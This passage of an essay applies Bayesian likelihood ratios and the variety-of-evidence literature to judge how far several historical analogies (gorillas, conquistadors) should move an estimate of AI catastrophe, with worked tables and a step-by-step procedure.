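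### Several analogies that need the same bridging premise

So far Tom's analogies have been independent, but real analogies seldom are. Suppose he cites the gorillas, the Neanderthals and the Aztecs. To apply any of these cases to AI, Nadia needs something like the premise that past contests between unequal groups are a fair guide to a contest between people and AI systems. This bridging premise could be false because a contest with AI would depend on things that never mattered before, or because people tend to retell only the contests with striking endings. Nadia gives it a 60% chance of being true. If it is false, she thinks Tom's cases are no evidence about AI either way.

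Call the bridging premise $B$ and the cases $E_1, \dots, E_n$. If $B$ and Power are both true, let $t$ be the probability that Tom can cite a case of this kind. A ratio of 3 means that the probability is $t/3$ if $B$ is true and Power is false. If $B$ is false, the probability doesn't depend on Power. Nadia assumes for now that it is $t$ again, since Tom could probably have found a story like this anyway. She also assumes that $B$ is independent of Power, and that the cases are independent of one another once we fix whether $B$ and Power are true. Averaging over whether $B$ is true gives

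$$P(E_1, \dots, E_n \mid \text{Power}) = 0.6\,t^n + 0.4\,t^n = t^n$$

$$P(E_1, \dots, E_n \mid \neg\text{Power}) = 0.6\left(\frac{t}{3}\right)^n + 0.4\,t^n$$

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels $t^n$ and leaves the combined likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/3^n}$$

For one analogy, the ratio is 1.67 rather than 3 because the bridging premise is in doubt. A second analogy raises it to 2.14 and a third to 2.37. The ratio can never pass 2.5, because there is always a 40% chance that Tom's cases are no guide to AI, in which case he would have had just as many to offer if Power were false.

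If each analogy had its own bridging premise, again with a probability of 60%, Nadia could multiply the separate ratios. Two would give 1.67 × 1.67, or 2.78, which is already more than an unlimited number of analogies with the same premise could give her. The effect on catastrophe, starting from 20%, is:

| Analogies on Power | Ratio, one shared premise | Catastrophe | Ratio, separate premises | Catastrophe |
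|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 25% | 1.67 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.14 | 27% | 2.78 | 29% |
| 3 | 2.37 | 28% | 4.63 | 33% |
| no limit | 2.50 | 29% | no limit | 40% |

A single analogy that Nadia trusted completely would raise her estimate to 30%. No number of analogies would raise it that far if they all depended on the same bridging premise, which she thinks is only 60% likely to be true.

If $b$ is the probability of the bridging premise and $r$ is the ratio each analogy would have if the premise were true, the general formula is

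$$\frac{1}{(1-b) + b/r^n}$$

and the limit is $1/(1-b)$. Changing $b$ matters much more than changing $r$:

| Probability of the bridging premise | Ratio of each analogy if it is true | One | Two | Three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.37 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 3 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 |

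Suppose Tom finds three much better cases, each of which would have a ratio of 10 instead of 3. The combined ratio rises only from 2.37 to 2.50. If he instead convinced Nadia that the bridging premise is 90% likely, his original three cases would have a combined ratio of 7.5. In this example, Tom would gain more by arguing that the history is relevant than by finding better cases, though people who argue from historical analogies usually spend their time on the history.

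### Is more independent evidence always better?

The comparison between shared and separate premises is an instance of what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. For example, measuring the speed of light once with each of two good clocks should be better than measuring it twice with one. The thesis has exceptions, some of which are relevant to Tom's analogies, although philosophers long treated it as a truism.

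The best-known exceptions come from Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. In their model, a scientist tests a hypothesis by checking for something that is more likely to happen if the hypothesis is true. She uses an instrument that may or may not be reliable. A reliable instrument always reports correctly. An unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the facts are. Her probability for the hypothesis $H$ after one positive report is

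$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,\bigl(pr + a(1-r)\bigr)}{\bigl(hp + (1-h)q\bigr)r + a(1-r)}$$

Here $h$ is her initial probability for the hypothesis, and $r$ is the probability that the instrument is reliable. The thing she is checking for happens with probability $p$ if the hypothesis is true and $q$ if it is false. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability $a$.

In one of their examples, $h$ is 50%, $p$ is 90%, $q$ is 10%, and $r$ and $a$ are both 20%. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. If the scientist repeats the test with the same instrument and gets another positive report, the probability rises to 80%. If the second positive report comes from a separate, equally doubtful instrument instead, the probability rises to only 77%.

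The same instrument does better here because the scientist is also learning about the instrument. She began by thinking it was probably a randomizer, but a randomizer of this kind gives positive reports only a fifth of the time, so two in a row suggest that it works after all. Her confidence in it goes from 20% to 38% and then to 76%. With two instruments, her confidence in each ends at 46%. Independence still has some value, but in this case the gain in trust outweighs it. When the scientist repeats a single test, this happens only if

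$$(1-a)(1-r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The instrument must therefore be more likely to be unreliable than reliable, and a positive report from an unreliable one must be fairly rare.

Bovens and Hartmann found that the conditions are different when the scientist checks for different things. This is closer to Tom's situation, since the gorillas and the Aztecs are different cases. A shared premise can then be better even when it is probably true. Nadia's example shows this only if we drop her assumption that Tom could cite a suitable case just as easily if the bridging premise were false. The next table compares this assumption with two others, keeping the bridging premise's probability at 60% and each case's ratio at 3 if the premise is true.

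| Chance of such a case if the bridging premise is false, compared with $t$ | One analogy | Two, shared premise | Two, separate premises | Confidence in the shared premise after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half | 2.00 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 77% |
| equal | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 45% |
| twice | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.96 | 17% |

If Tom would have had trouble finding such cases unless past contests were a fair guide, finding two raises Nadia's confidence in the bridging premise, and her confidence in Power ends up slightly higher than if the cases relied on separate premises. If he would have found them even more easily when the premise was false, she is less confident in Power after his second story than after his first, because she now has good reason to suspect that he could find a story to support any claim.

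For most historical analogies about AI, a chance equal to $t$ or higher seems more realistic. History contains many contests between unequal groups, and a speaker who wants a dramatic example can nearly always find one. Tom, for example, left out the mosquitoes. Kokotajlo's third conquest is a partial exception, because he says he predicted it before he had heard of it, and the prediction could have failed. This reduces the worry that he picked his cases for their outcomes, but not the worry that conquests have little in common with AI. A more thorough approach would be to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every European expedition of fewer than a thousand soldiers in the sixteenth century, and count the failures too.

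### Critics and defenders of the thesis

The exceptions depend on how an unreliable source behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to treating it as a randomizer, because many unreliable sources are biased and make the same mistake every time, like a scale that always reads two kilograms too high. In his model, an unreliable source either always gives positive reports or always gives negative ones, so a second positive report on the same point from the same source adds no evidence. With the numbers from the example above, the probability of the hypothesis would stay at 65% after a second report from the same instrument, while a report from a separate instrument would still raise it to 77%. The variety-of-evidence thesis therefore holds in this model, at least when we compare fully shared sources with fully separate ones.

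This rescue doesn't work for every kind of variety. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish between evidence from sources that would go wrong for different reasons and evidence about different aspects of the hypothesis. More variety of the second kind sometimes weakens support for the hypothesis, even if unreliable sources are biased in Claveau's sense.

One of their examples can be told as a story about a medical laboratory. A doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has a disease. Each of two signs appears in a third of people who have the disease and in only 1% of people who don't. She is 75% sure that the laboratory is reliable. If it isn't, there is a one in three chance that it reports everything as positive, and otherwise it reports everything as negative. When the laboratory reports one of the signs, her probability for the disease rises to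 79%. When it also reports the other sign, her probability falls to 67%, because even patients with the disease seldom have both signs, and a laboratory that reports everything as positive is now the more likely explanation. Her probability that the laboratory is doing this rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If the laboratory had only repeated its test for the first sign, her probability for the disease would have stayed at 79%.

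Claveau and Grenier then considered sources and signs that are partly independent, and found more exceptions. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Even for the kind of variety that did worse, more variety helps in about 75% of the combinations of values. Some of those combinations may hardly ever occur, though, so variety may not help 75% of the time in practice.

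Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, defends the thesis against part of this criticism. He points out that Claveau's measure of partial independence between sources can produce negative probabilities. For some values, the probability that one source is reliable while the other always gives negative reports is about −0.3%. Landes proposes a simpler measure, in which the probabilities change linearly as the sources go from fully dependent to fully independent. With this measure, partial independence creates no new exceptions to the thesis.

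His criticism casts some doubt on the 3 to 1 figure, since Claveau and Grenier used the same measure. But it doesn't affect the laboratory example, which involves no partial independence. It doesn't remove the original exceptions either, and Landes says the thesis does not emerge "vindicated".

For Tom's analogies, the most useful result comes from a model in which reliable sources also make mistakes. Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, written with Barbara Osimani, notes that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument never starts to look too good to be true. In the newer model, a biased source gives positive reports more often than a reliable one, whatever the facts are, but not every time. The thesis still has exceptions, though over a considerably smaller range of values. Separate sources are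 better than a shared one whenever

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{false positives}}\ \text{for a reliable source} \;>\; \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{false positives}}\ \text{for a biased source}$$

A shared source is better only if a positive report from a biased source is stronger evidence than one from a reliable source, which would be strange. In Nadia's example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1. So if Tom picks his cases for their outcomes, she can rely on the ordinary view that separate premises are better than a shared one. She would need the exceptions only if such cases were hard to find.

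### A procedure for combining arguments

These results suggest an order of work for a reader with several analogies and a theoretical argument:

1. Write down the premises that catastrophe requires and give each a probability. Note which pieces of history have already influenced these figures.
2. Match each analogy to the premise it bears on. If an analogy bears on two premises, treat each separately.
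3. Estimate the likelihood ratio the analogy would have for that premise if its bridging premise were true. If the history has already influenced the figure for the premise, use a ratio of 1.
4. Write down the bridging premises and group the analogies that share one.
5. Give each bridging premise a probability, and ask how easily somebody could have found such cases if it were false.
6. Work out one combined ratio for each group.
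7. Multiply the ratios of separate groups that bear on the same premise, update that premise, and only then combine the premises into a probability of catastrophe.
8. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs.

Suppose Tom offers the species, conquest and evolution analogies. The first two bear on Power and share the bridging premise about past contests, so their combined ratio is 2.14 and Power rises to 68%. The evolution analogy bears on Goals and uses a different bridging premise, that AI training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. Nadia gives this premise a 60% probability too, so the ratio is 1.67 and Goals rises from 40% to 53%. The probability of catastrophe is then 36%.

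If she had counted three independent reasons for catastrophe with a ratio of 3 each, she would have reached 87%. If instead her 40% for Goals already reflected the evolution story, as it might if she had taken it from Carlsmith's report, she should leave that figure unchanged and stop at 27%.

### Counting arguments

The number of analogies depends partly on how the speaker divides them up. Tom could tell Nadia about gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans separately, or he could say once that people now control what happens to the other great apes. The facts are the same, so she gets the same answer either way if she does the calculation properly. Once she knows what happened to the gorillas, she would expect much the same for chimpanzees whether or not AI systems can take over, so the chimpanzee case has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

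Formal measures of variety can have a similar problem. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) criticises two Bayesian definitions of variety because they depend on the wording of the evidence rather than any real property of it. Nadia avoids this if she judges each new story given everything Tom has already told her.

### Discarding an analogy because it overlaps

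An analogy that shares a premise with another can still add evidence, but people who notice the overlap sometimes mistakenly discard it. In Nadia's example, adding a second analogy with the same bridging premise raises the combined ratio from 1.67 to 2.14. If she were 90% sure of that premise, the second analogy would double the ratio, from 2.5 to 5.

Even if Nadia gives the conquistadors almost no weight in her estimate for Power, they could still affect her estimate for Goals, because they are a counterexample to the idea that understanding morality keeps an agent from seizing power.

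### Forgetting that doubt spreads

When several arguments share a premise, an objection to that premise weakens all of them. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes an intelligence agency that receives several reports of weapons of mass destruction in a foreign country. Each new report makes the agency more confident. If the agency then learns that all the sources used the same flawed approach, it has to reconsider every report rather than discard just one.

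Suppose Nadia has heard three analogies that share a bridging premise, and her probability of catastrophe is 28%. A critic then persuades her to lower her probability for that premise from 60% to 30%. The combined ratio drops from 2.37 to 1.41, and her probability of catastrophe drops to 23%. If each analogy had its own bridging premise, she would have been at 33% before the objection, and the same objection to one premise would have lowered her only to 31%. If the critic refuted the premise completely, she would fall back to 20% in the shared case, but only to 29% if it were one of three separate premises.

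People seem able to reason this way when somebody points out the connection. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, participants trusted sources less after learning that the sources had attended the same bad school. The connection between two historical analogies is easier to miss, so a listener may accept an objection to the gorilla analogy ("AI isn't a species") and still believe the conquistador analogy, without noticing that the same objection might apply to it.

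Nadia may also be unsure how probable the bridging premise is. Suppose she can say only that its probability is between 40% and 80%. With one analogy, her probability of catastrophe is between 23% and 27%. With three that share the premise, it is between 25% and 33%. The extra analogies raise her estimate, but they also make its range almost twice as wide, because more of the estimate now depends on the uncertain premise. Landes and Destercke, in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, also distinguish raising support for a hypothesis from reducing uncertainty about it, and they find that more varied evidence guarantees neither. To narrow her range, Nadia would have to find out whether past contests are a fair guide to AI, and adding a fourth analogy to a conquest wouldn't help her much with that.
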